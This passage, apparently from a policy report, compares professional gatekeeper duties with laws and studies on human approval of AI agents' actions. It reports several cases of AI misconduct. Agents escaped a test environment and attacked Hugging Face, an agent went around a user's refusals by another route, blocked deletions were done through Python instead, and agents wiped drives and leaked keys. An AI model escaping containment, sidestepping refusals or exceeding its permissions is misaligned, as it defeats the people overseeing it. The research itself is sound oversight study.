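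The Law Society of Scotland has a more specific objection, reported in Scottish Legal News' *Law Society*. When the society finds serious problems at a law firm, it can currently step in to complete a client's house purchase. Under the reform, the FCA could stop a firm from handling property sales while the firm still held buyers' money, and the society believes neither regulator would then have the power to complete the purchases. This is a good reason to fix the bill, but not necessarily to abandon the transfer.

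A single supervisor should make it harder for firms to seek out a lenient one, and the FCA does not represent the firms it inspects. But in 2011 its predecessor found the same weaknesses in how banks handled politicians that it had found ten years earlier, so replacing a professional body with a state regulator may not make client checks more thoughtful. Much will depend on whether the FCA's inspectors read files closely enough to notice an implausible explanation.

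### The lawyers' case for confidentiality

Lawyers also object on principle. A client who fears being reported may withhold facts the lawyer needs, or never ask for advice, including advice that would have kept him within the law. Bar associations argue that lawyers must be independent of the state because they defend people against it. The planned transfer to the FCA, which is accountable to the Treasury and Parliament, makes this concern more pressing.

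Courts have disagreed about how far to accept the argument. Tilahun lists successful challenges to gatekeeper duties in Canada, Jamaica and Nigeria, and less successful ones in Belgium, France and Britain.

A Canadian law required lawyers to identify clients, record details of the money they handled and keep the records. It also let officials from the financial intelligence unit search law offices without a warrant. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Federation of Law Societies of Canada* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that these searches were unreasonable under the constitution because they did not protect privileged material well enough. A majority also held that the state cannot impose duties on lawyers that undermine their commitment to their clients' causes. The majority thought the law made lawyers collect more information than ethical practice called for, and that clients could reasonably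 see them as agents of the state. Canada had already stopped trying to make lawyers report suspicious transactions, so the court struck down a milder duty than the one European lawyers have.

The European Court of Human Rights upheld that stronger duty in *Michaud v. France* (2012), a case brought by a Paris lawyer. It accepted that reporting clients interferes with confidentiality protected by human rights law, but found the interference proportionate for two reasons. The duty applied when lawyers took part in deals such as property sales, but not when they defended clients in court. French lawyers also sent their reports to the president of their bar, who checked that the law required disclosure before passing them to the authorities.

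The two judgments therefore leave room for similar rules. Both courts gave confidentiality great weight and looked closely at how the state would obtain the information. A narrow duty, with an independent lawyer screening what the state receives, is easier to defend than a general right to search files.

Supporters of the gatekeeper rules reply that privilege has never covered helping with a crime. In English law, a client who consults a solicitor in order to commit fraud can't claim privilege for the conversation, even if the solicitor is innocent. This answers the claim that confidentiality must be absolute, but it is less help to a solicitor who only suspects a crime. She may not know whether her client is a fraudster or an honest man with poor records, and if he is honest, reporting him discloses information he had a right to keep private.

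These objections apply much more to reporting a client than to refusing one. A lawyer can ask where the money came from and turn the client away without telling the state anything. Canada's own law societies require lawyers to identify clients and limit the cash they accept. Confidentiality therefore doesn't justify failing to ask how the buyer got £400,000.

Practising lawyers also complain about having to report minor offences. Sarah Kebbell, a legal scholar, interviewed solicitors and compliance staff at large British firms for *Everybody's Looking at Nothing* (2017). She argued that the law burdens them disproportionately because it covers the proceeds of any crime, however minor. Lawyers working on a company takeover may have to report a technical breach of a regulation that has nothing to do with organized crime. Filing such reports could easily lead lawyers to treat the duty as a formality.

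### Laws on company formation and what providers do

Corporate service providers cannot usually claim legal privilege, so governments have more freedom to license and inspect them, but many governments do neither. In those places anyone can form and sell companies, and a supervisor that wanted to inspect the sellers would first have to identify them.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared the law in 61 countries and territories with the results of the undercover emails. Its measure of the law covered financial secrecy and money laundering generally, including client checks, ownership rules and bearer shares. Around 2000, rich countries mostly had stricter laws than offshore centres. By 2015, after years of outside pressure, the offshore centres had generally overtaken them.

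Places with stricter laws in 2010 tended to have stricter providers, but the laws explained only about 17% of the variation in behaviour. American providers were much laxer than expected from US law. British providers also did somewhat worse than expected, especially compared with those in Britain's overseas territories and dependencies.

Several places, including Jersey and the Cayman Islands, license and inspect providers, and no provider there offered the invented consultants an untraceable company. Licensing gives providers something to lose and supervisors a list of whom to inspect. But the threat of being blacklisted may explain some of these places' success. Inspections can also come too late, as in the Seychelles, where auditors reached Mossack Fonseca's local office only after the leak.

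When the researchers repeated the email experiment in 2020 and 2021, they found no sign of the improvement that ten years of new rules should have brought. Providers offered a company without requiring documents in response to 10% of emails, up from 8.7% a decade earlier. The share of emails that led to a request for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%, so some providers may have become more cautious. Part of the change may come from having a different sample, because the researchers searched more thoroughly for providers the second time, and some firms had closed while others had opened.

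Findley and colleagues suggest one possible reason. The decade's main reform was the public register of company owners, which generally accepted whatever name a company entered, so a government could open a register without making any provider ask for a passport.

### When clients move to unlicensed firms

Stricter licensing can also push business towards firms that have no licence. HM Treasury acknowledges that some British firms may be able to switch supervisors or work at the edge of a supervisor's remit. In 2024–25, the SRA recorded 29 reports of law firms that had not sought the approval they needed to provide company services. OPBAS found that one small accountancy body did not adequately understand the risks of company services, although many of its members sold these services.

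The Netherlands has more experience with this problem. Dutch trust offices provide foreign-owned companies with directors, addresses and administration, and since 2004 they have needed a licence from the central bank. A tougher law that took effect in 2019 required stronger compliance and audit functions, and banned trust offices from serving a client to whom they had also given tax advice. The number of licensed offices fell sharply over the following years, and officials became concerned about firms that carried on without a licence. Some split the service so that one firm supplied the address and another the bookkeeping, and neither appeared to be running a trust office.

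The fall in licences does not show that the law failed. Weak firms may have closed, which was part of the law's purpose, while others merged or lost clients because tax rules changed. To judge whether the law worked, a supervisor would need to know where the departing clients went, but unlicensed firms do not report their clients to it.

A stricter law can let more bad clients through if it drives them to unlicensed firms, as a made-up example shows. Suppose licensed firms catch half of all bad clients, and a stricter law raises that to 80%. If every bad client stays with a licensed firm, the share that gets through falls from 50% to 20%. But if 40% of them move to unlicensed firms that check nothing, all of those get through, along with a fifth of the rest, for a total of 52%. The total exceeds the original 50% once more than 37.5% of bad clients move. Honest clients have less reason to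 leave, so the licensed firms' files would look better than before.

To prevent this, a supervisor has to look for firms that are not on its list. The FCA's planned register could help, because a bank could check whether the firm that set up a company was allowed to do so. But a customer who used an unlicensed firm could tell the bank that he had filed the papers himself.

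## Laws and standards that require people to approve AI actions

Anti-money-laundering law requires a notary to refuse a deed when the checks are incomplete, but few AI rules are as specific. As of December 2026, most AI rules in force or pending require an organization to have someone who can intervene, and only a handful require a person to approve a particular action before it happens.

### The EU AI Act

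The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and education. *Article 14*, the act's rule on human oversight, requires the companies that develop these systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends.

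Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organization that uses the system, called the deployer, must choose overseers who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Neither article generally requires anyone to approve a decision before it takes effect. A bank whose system turns down hundreds of loan applications an hour might comply with Article 14 if a trained employee watches the results and can override them. The Act also sorts systems mainly by their purpose, so it misses many of the actions that matter most with AI agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but one that pays a company's suppliers or deletes its records usually isn't, even though a mistake could be impossible to undo.

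The Act comes closest to requiring a real sign-off in its rule on remote biometric identification, for example when a system matches a face in a crowd to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the system's logs must identify them. The preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It also allows both people to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. The second person could therefore defer to the first, as Mossack Fonseca and its banks deferred to each other. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for police, border control, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, and these authorities are among the most likely users.

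Police face a different check when they use such a system on recorded images to search for a particular suspect. They must ask a court, or an administrative authority whose decision is binding, for authorization. If it refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The approver is outside the police force and loses no business by refusing. But the police may ask up to 48 hours late, and they don't need authorization to first identify a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts.

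None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them a week beforehand. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if it doesn't. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in November 2027 and use it for years without the Act requiring the employer to assign anyone to oversee it.

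Some companies are preparing for the oversight duty much as law firms prepared for inspections. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams asked for evidence of human oversight tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person could recognize a mistake. A position paper, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Regulators with thousands of systems to cover will be tempted to use checklists.

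### Decisions based solely on automated processing

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A company can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result.

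Because of the word "solely", a company could try to avoid the rule by paying someone to click "approve" on whatever the computer recommends. European data-protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a company can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A lender then can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee who nearly always follows the score.

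Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 clarified what counts as real human review by putting a similar test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling determined the result. But the Act also reduced the number of situations in which the law requires a human reviewer. Organizations can now make most solely automated decisions without meeting the old exceptions, provided they tell people and allow them to object.

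Data-protection law protects the people decisions are about, so it would apply if an agent cut off someone's benefits, but not if an agent sent a company's savings to a fraudster.

### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California has gone further for employees. From 1 July 2027, an employer there may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. No other American state has such a ban, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 30 September 2026. He had vetoed a first attempt in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026).

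If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate its output. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the reviewer may use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, peer reviews and witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it against the employee. This ban is close to a gatekeeper's duty to refuse, and stronger than anything in Article 14.

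The legislature weakened the bill somewhat before it became law. An earlier version required the reviewer to carry out "an independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. As CDF describes the law, a reviewer could reread the figures the system used and agree with them, even if they were wrong. An employer can also argue that the system was only one of several factors, in which case the law requires no corroboration.

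The penalties are small. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists a civil penalty of $500 per violation and shows that legislators deleted a provision letting workers sue for damages. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. If a careful review takes a manager eight hours at $60 an hour, it costs $480. An employer that considered only a single $500 penalty would save money by skipping reviews unless it expected prosecutors to discover at least 96% of the missing ones. However, the law also allows other remedies, and an employer who dismisses someone on bad data risks a wider legal dispute.

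### Rules written for AI agents

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority has published the most detailed advice on approving AI agents' actions, in a framework it launched in January 2026 and revised in May. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents the framework as guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the view that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale. Companies should therefore choose the points at which an agent must stop and ask. It suggests four kinds:

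- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as making a payment or permanently deleting data
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- actions that the user has asked to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

The request should be short and make the risk clear. For a high-risk action, the company can require the approver to write a justification before approving or rejecting it. This avoids the common arrangement in which approving takes one click but rejecting requires an explanation. If the approver is unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the framework suggests blocking the action, which is the opposite of the default in Britain's consent regime.

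One of the framework's examples is CodeBuddy, a programming agent made by the Chinese company Tencent. By default, it can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, and that approval lasts for one session. Approval to run a shell command, an instruction to the computer's operating system, can be permanent for a project or command. This spares the programmer from answering the same question repeatedly, but a permanent approval covers later commands that nobody has read. CodeBuddy therefore asks again if a later command looks suspicious, so the programmer's protection depends on the software that detects such commands.

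IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers. A company can track how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, because few rejections and fast answers may mean that they aren't reading the requests. But if only one request in a thousand is bad, even a perfect approver will reject only 0.1% of requests. The framework also suggests using data to find "outlier" approvers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm, though if most of the staff approve everything, the outlier could be the only careful one.

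Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has issued guidelines on AI risk management for banks and other financial institutions. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) records that they explicitly cover AI agents and take effect on 7 October 2027. Breaking MAS guidelines isn't in itself an offence, but it can affect how MAS judges an institution's risk. Allen & Gledhill's *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* says that a companion framework, SAFR, defines how an institution authorizes an agent's individual actions, when a person becomes involved and what the institution records at each decision. In payments, for example, agents can carry out routine transactions within a mandate set in advance. A bank would approve the mandate's limits once, and a person would review only the transactions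 that fall outside them.

A bill in the US Congress would also have people mainly approve an agent's mandate rather than its individual actions. Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill is mainly about competition, and the "gatekeeper" in its full title refers to large online platforms. It would require these platforms to admit agents that act for their users, for instance by shopping or managing an account.

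The discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026) defines these agents as ones that a user has expressly authorized within a limited scope and can dismiss at any time. An agent would need specific authorization to pass its powers to another company's agent, but not to make each purchase. It would have to keep real-time records for the user and act with the care of a prudent person. No contract or user consent could waive these duties, so a company couldn't defend a careless agent on the grounds that the customer had clicked "I agree".

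When Warner presented the bill, he cited a recent attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had reported that its own agents carried out the attack after escaping a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. Requiring users' authorization would have done little to prevent this attack, because the agents were not working for a user who could withhold it, and an approval rule restrains only agents that can't act without approval.

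Other bills in the United States would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This is more like licensing notaries than requiring a notary to sign each deed. The government would decide once, based on tests, before anyone knew which payments or deletions the model's users would ask for. A company with this approval could still let its agents act without asking anyone.

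### How the rules compare

The table shows what each rule requires of an approval. "Not stated" means that the rule does not address the point, although employment law or company policies may.

| Rule | Which actions | Who approves | What they must know | Can they refuse without penalty? | What record | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general oversight | None in particular, but a person must be able to override or stop the system | Staff chosen by the deployer | The system's limits and how to interpret its output | They can override it; protection not stated | System logs, kept for six months or more | Developer and deployer |
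| EU AI Act, biometric matches | Acting on an identification | Two competent people | As above | They can decline to confirm; protection not stated | Logs that identify both people | Developer and deployer |
| EU AI Act, police searches | Searching recorded images for a suspect | A court or administrative authority | Whether the use is strictly necessary for a specific case | Yes for a court; otherwise not stated | Police file and annual reports | The police authority |
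| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions about a person, unless an exception applies | Someone with authority to change the decision | All the relevant data | They can change it; protection not stated | No specific record of the review | The organization |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on a system | A human reviewer | The data behind the output, or other evidence | The employer may not use uncorroborated output; protection for the reviewer not stated | Written notice to the employee | The employer |
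| Singapore's framework for agents | High-stakes, irreversible, unusual or user-chosen actions | People with relevant expertise | The action, its risk and how agents fail | They can reject; protection not stated | Audits of approvals, sometimes a written reason | Nobody, under the framework itself |
| AI AGENT Act (draft) | Appointing an agent, or letting it pass on its powers | The user | Not stated | Yes, and the user can revoke authority later | Real-time record of the agent's actions | The agent's provider |

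Protection for approvers who refuse is the most common gap in these rules. Several let the approver refuse but don't stop an employer from giving a poor appraisal to someone who keeps delaying profitable work. California's law prohibits retaliation against employees who assert their rights under it. That clearly covers a worker who asks for the data behind a dismissal, but much less clearly covers a human resources manager who won't corroborate one.

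Records usually show what the system did more clearly than why a person agreed to it. A log could show that two people confirmed a face match at 10:42, but not whether either looked at the second photograph for more than a moment. Singapore's optional written justification is an exception, but an approver could write "looks fine" with little thought, just as a solicitor can mark a client "low risk".

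The rules also put little legal risk on the individual approver. The AI Act's fines for breaching the oversight duties, which can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, fall on the developer or deployer. Fining the company is fair to an employee who has little control over the system, and it gives the company a reason to organize oversight well, although the company also gains when its staff approve quickly.

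### Why lawmakers want a person involved

Lawmakers give several reasons for these rules, and each would require something different from the approver. The oldest is dignity, and the AI Act's preamble describes human oversight as part of developing AI that respects human dignity and personal autonomy. On this view, someone who loses a job is entitled to have a person consider the case, even if a computer would make fewer mistakes, so the approver must be willing to listen to the person affected. Having two strangers correctly confirm a face match would not meet that requirement, and a payment between two companies barely involves dignity.

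A more practical reason to require approval is to correct errors, which is also the reason for the two-person rule. This justifies an approver only if they catch the system's mistakes at a reasonable cost. The European Commission saw that they might not when it proposed the forerunner of Article 22 in 1992. It warned that a computer's result can seem so objective that a human decision-maker gives it too much weight and abdicates responsibility.

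Lawmakers also want someone to hold responsible. MLex's *Calif. legislature approves No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the California law, as saying that "AI must remain a tool controlled by humans". Under IMDA's framework, companies should make people "meaningfully accountable" for agents. An approver can be blamed because their name is on a record, but to be responsible they must also know what the agent is doing and be able to control it. Otherwise, they would be in much the same position as the nominee director who fronted 184 firms.

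### Green's objection

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that all of them depended on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, which the evidence suggested they could not do.

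His second and more original argument is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it is worse than useless, because it makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can answer critics of an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the algorithm can blame the official.

Whether a weak rule does net harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an algorithm makes 100 harmful mistakes a year and reviewers catch 20 of them. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, the rule prevents 20 mistakes. If the agency adopted the algorithm only because the rule made it look safe, and officials working alone would have made no such mistakes, the rule causes 80. The rule then does more harm than good on average if there is more than a 20% chance that the agency would not have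 adopted the algorithm without it. If officials would have made 60 mistakes themselves, that threshold rises to 50%. Green's argument is therefore strongest for controversial systems that an agency would struggle to defend without a human reviewer.

Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the system. This would move the main decision earlier, when it is still easy to refuse. The proposal would be better suited to a city buying one system to allocate housing than to a company that changes its agents' tasks every week.

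Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful about overseers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets out four conditions a person must meet to oversee a system effectively: enough power over it, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role. If they are right, Green's evidence is a reason to write better rules. But his objection would still apply to a rule that only listed these conditions, since a company could assert that its staff met them. Testing whether overseers catch planted mistakes would answer his objection more directly.

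Green was also writing mainly about algorithms that make predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. An official usually can't check such a prediction when making the decision. Some of an agent's actions are easier to check. A person with the invoice can see whether the agent is about to pay the right supplier the right amount, and can stop a wrong payment without understanding how the agent works. A change to thousands of lines of software is much harder to check, and an approver who can't follow it is in nearly the same position as an official given a prediction.

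## How people behave when asked to approve AI agents' actions

Software developers have reviewed more requests from AI agents than anyone else. A coding agent, which writes and runs software on a developer's computer, may ask dozens of times a day for permission to run a command, change a file or open a website. Most of the evidence on how people respond therefore comes from developers, who understand what the agent is doing better than most other approvers would.

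### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used coding agent, accepted 93% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, puts the share at 97%. The two figures may cover different users and kinds of request, so they don't prove that people became less careful.

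Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented before starting a task, so they read some of what it shows them. But a plan is easier to follow than a command, and users may reject one just because they want the work done differently.

Many users set their agents to act without asking for approval. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let it run certain commands without permission. Anthropic estimates that 5% allowed any command and 43% had rules with nearly the same effect. A typical rule let the agent run any Python program, including ones not yet written. A quarter of sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

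Experienced users delegate more to AI agents. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

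That is a reasonable way to supervise work that can be undone. However, people most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Many interruptions were therefore meant to get the work done rather than to prevent harm. A person is also unlikely to interrupt in time to stop a command that deletes a database in a second.

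### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Usage records can't show whether approvers would notice a bad request, so Anthropic planted one, much as Findley and colleagues had approached company formation firms as invented consultants. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permissions. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command.

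Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Fatigue can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

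Anthropic's automatic check, an AI model that judges each command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring approval from both the model and a person would have stopped 943. If the testers had caught the commands the model missed at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have stopped about 16. Some commands were apparently hard for both people and the model to catch, which reduces the value of a second approval.

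Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it published the study when it made the automatic check the default in a product it sells. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer whose company's customer records were at risk might read more carefully. In an earlier Anthropic test, the automatic check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The company advised against using the check to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

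Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Eighteen requests in a simulated day

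People without a software background may soon have to approve agents' actions too. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 such people to supervise an AI assistant through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the task called for.

One group had to approve or refuse every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model did not approve on its own, including all seven unrequested ones. A third group chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, then decided the "ask" cases themselves. The table shows how often people approved each unrequested action when the assistant asked.

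| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked when the model did not allow it | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
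| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| **All seven** | **40%** | **46%** | **67%** |

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted any action outside the task as overreach, even if the person was happy to have it done, and many people would welcome a call to confirm their flight. Excluding that call, the group that decided on every action approved 32% of the unrequested ones. It is harder to explain why a third of that group let the assistant read private messages.

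Approval fatigue probably explains little of this, because the whole study took about 11 minutes and people who saw ten requests did no better than those who saw 18. Participants may have assumed that an action that sounded useful must be part of the job. This resembles automation bias, although the prompts did not recommend approval. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare how people judge the same request from an AI assistant and from a human assistant.

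Writing rules in advance did not protect people either. The group that did this chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. In total, it stopped about 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group that decided everything stopped 60%. Yan added some people to the rule-writing group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a company can't ask its approvers to find out whether they are effective.

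Yan's participants caught a much larger share of bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. The participants had no other task, and more than a third of their requests were bad. The testers were busy with a coding task and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Most approvers, including people who form companies, work in conditions more like the testers'.

### Whether to ask less often

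If people stop paying attention when they get too many requests, requiring approval for every action may be less safe than requiring it for fewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models an approver who tires with each request and finds that the safest policy is to ask about only some of the agent's actions.

The rates from Anthropic's experiment can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a person catches 5% of dangerous commands when asked about every command, and 17% of the dangerous commands they see when asked only occasionally. Asking occasionally is then safer if the software that chooses what to ask about picks out more than about 29% of the dangerous commands, because 17% of 29% is about 5%. If it picked out 80%, the person would stop nearly 14% of all dangerous commands, almost three times as many as when asked about every command.

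But 86% would still go ahead, so asking less often is not enough. Yan also found that cutting the requests from 18 to ten did not make people noticeably better at refusing the bad ones. The software also needs a workable definition of a risky action, and people don't fully agree on one. Reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* agreed only moderately.

### Requests that don't show the consequences

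Approvers can't judge some prompts, however carefully they read them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Agents had wiped entire drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage could not be fully repaired.

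Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide, and some involved both problems. A prompt that lacks information may, for example, show only a standard command that assembles a program from its parts. If one of those parts is malicious, the command can also copy the user's private security key. The user then knows as little about what they are approving as Luther Denis did about the firms he fronted.

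These reports can't show how often review fails, because few people post online about an approval prompt that saved their files. Of the 290 reports, 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused demonstrated harm. Zhong and colleagues attribute more of the reports to the AI model (168) and to the software that runs it (218) than to users, though many reports have several causes. That software often checks the wording of a command but not its effect. If it blocks the usual command for deleting a file, the agent can delete the file with a short Python program instead.

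The researchers built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files they affect. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent itself noticed the damage in the list of changes and undid it. In the other three, the system held the changes for the user to accept or reject.

### What developers report about themselves

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time.

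About 77% of the developers said they looked more closely when a request involved writing or deleting something or giving the agent extra powers over the computer, and 56% said they would never grant it full administrative control. If they do what they say, they may be less careless than the 97% approval rate suggests, because they may be saving their attention for the requests that matter. But people tend to describe their own habits favorably, and Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands.

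Time pressure came up repeatedly in the interviews. One developer complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described skipping review when a deadline was three hours away. A deadline gives approvers a reason to say yes even when, unlike the loan officers, they aren't paid by volume.

Refusing a request did not always stop the agent. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He could not tell whether the new route was consistent with his refusals. A client turned away by a company formation firm has to find another firm, but an AI agent may find another way to do the same thing within seconds, without anyone's approval.

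### Reviewing code that AI has written

When someone proposes a change to shared software, a colleague usually reviews it before it goes in. These proposals are called pull requests, and agents now write many of them. The reviewer can see the full text, take hours over it and send it back with comments, so the task is much closer to a notary reading a deed than to a developer answering an approval prompt.

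*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' changes to public software projects during seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The average number of comments on particular lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last. The same reviewers approved fewer changes written by people over this period, so they were not becoming more lenient in general.

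Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than growing, well-founded trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on, and the companies updated their agents during the study. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved, so the results are consistent with careless reviewers, better agents or both.

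Scrutiny has also fallen for code changes with no traceable AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects at 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with traceable AI use and by 54% for the rest. People were also less likely to review the AI-assisted changes at all, typically by about eight percentage points. Some of the other changes may have involved AI that left no trace. Comments may also have fallen because reviewers had more to read or left routine comments to automated tools.

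*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that lighter review may do little harm. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the number of changes per developer had almost doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before and increasingly approved them without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the rate of later fixes.

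Reversals did not rise as reviewers became busier, which challenges the view that human review had been stopping a lot of bad code. Automated reviewers, which soon covered more changes than people did, may have caught the mistakes instead. The AI may also have written code at least as good as the developers', or the earlier human reviews may have caught little.

A flat reversal rate is weaker evidence about rare, serious mistakes. In a made-up example, developers reverse 2% of 100,000 changes. If lighter review let through 20 additional serious security flaws and developers reversed every one, the rate would rise only from 2% to 2.02%. If nobody noticed the flaws, the rate would not rise at all. A flat rate on twice as many changes also means about twice as many reversals.

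Mistakes in software are also unusually easy to undo. A team can reverse a faulty change, often before any customer sees it, but may not be able to recover a payment to a fraudster. The results from He and colleagues therefore give a company good reason to relax review of changes that it can easily undo and that automated tests cover. They are much weaker evidence about consequential actions, which the approval rules are meant for.

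### Losing the skill to check

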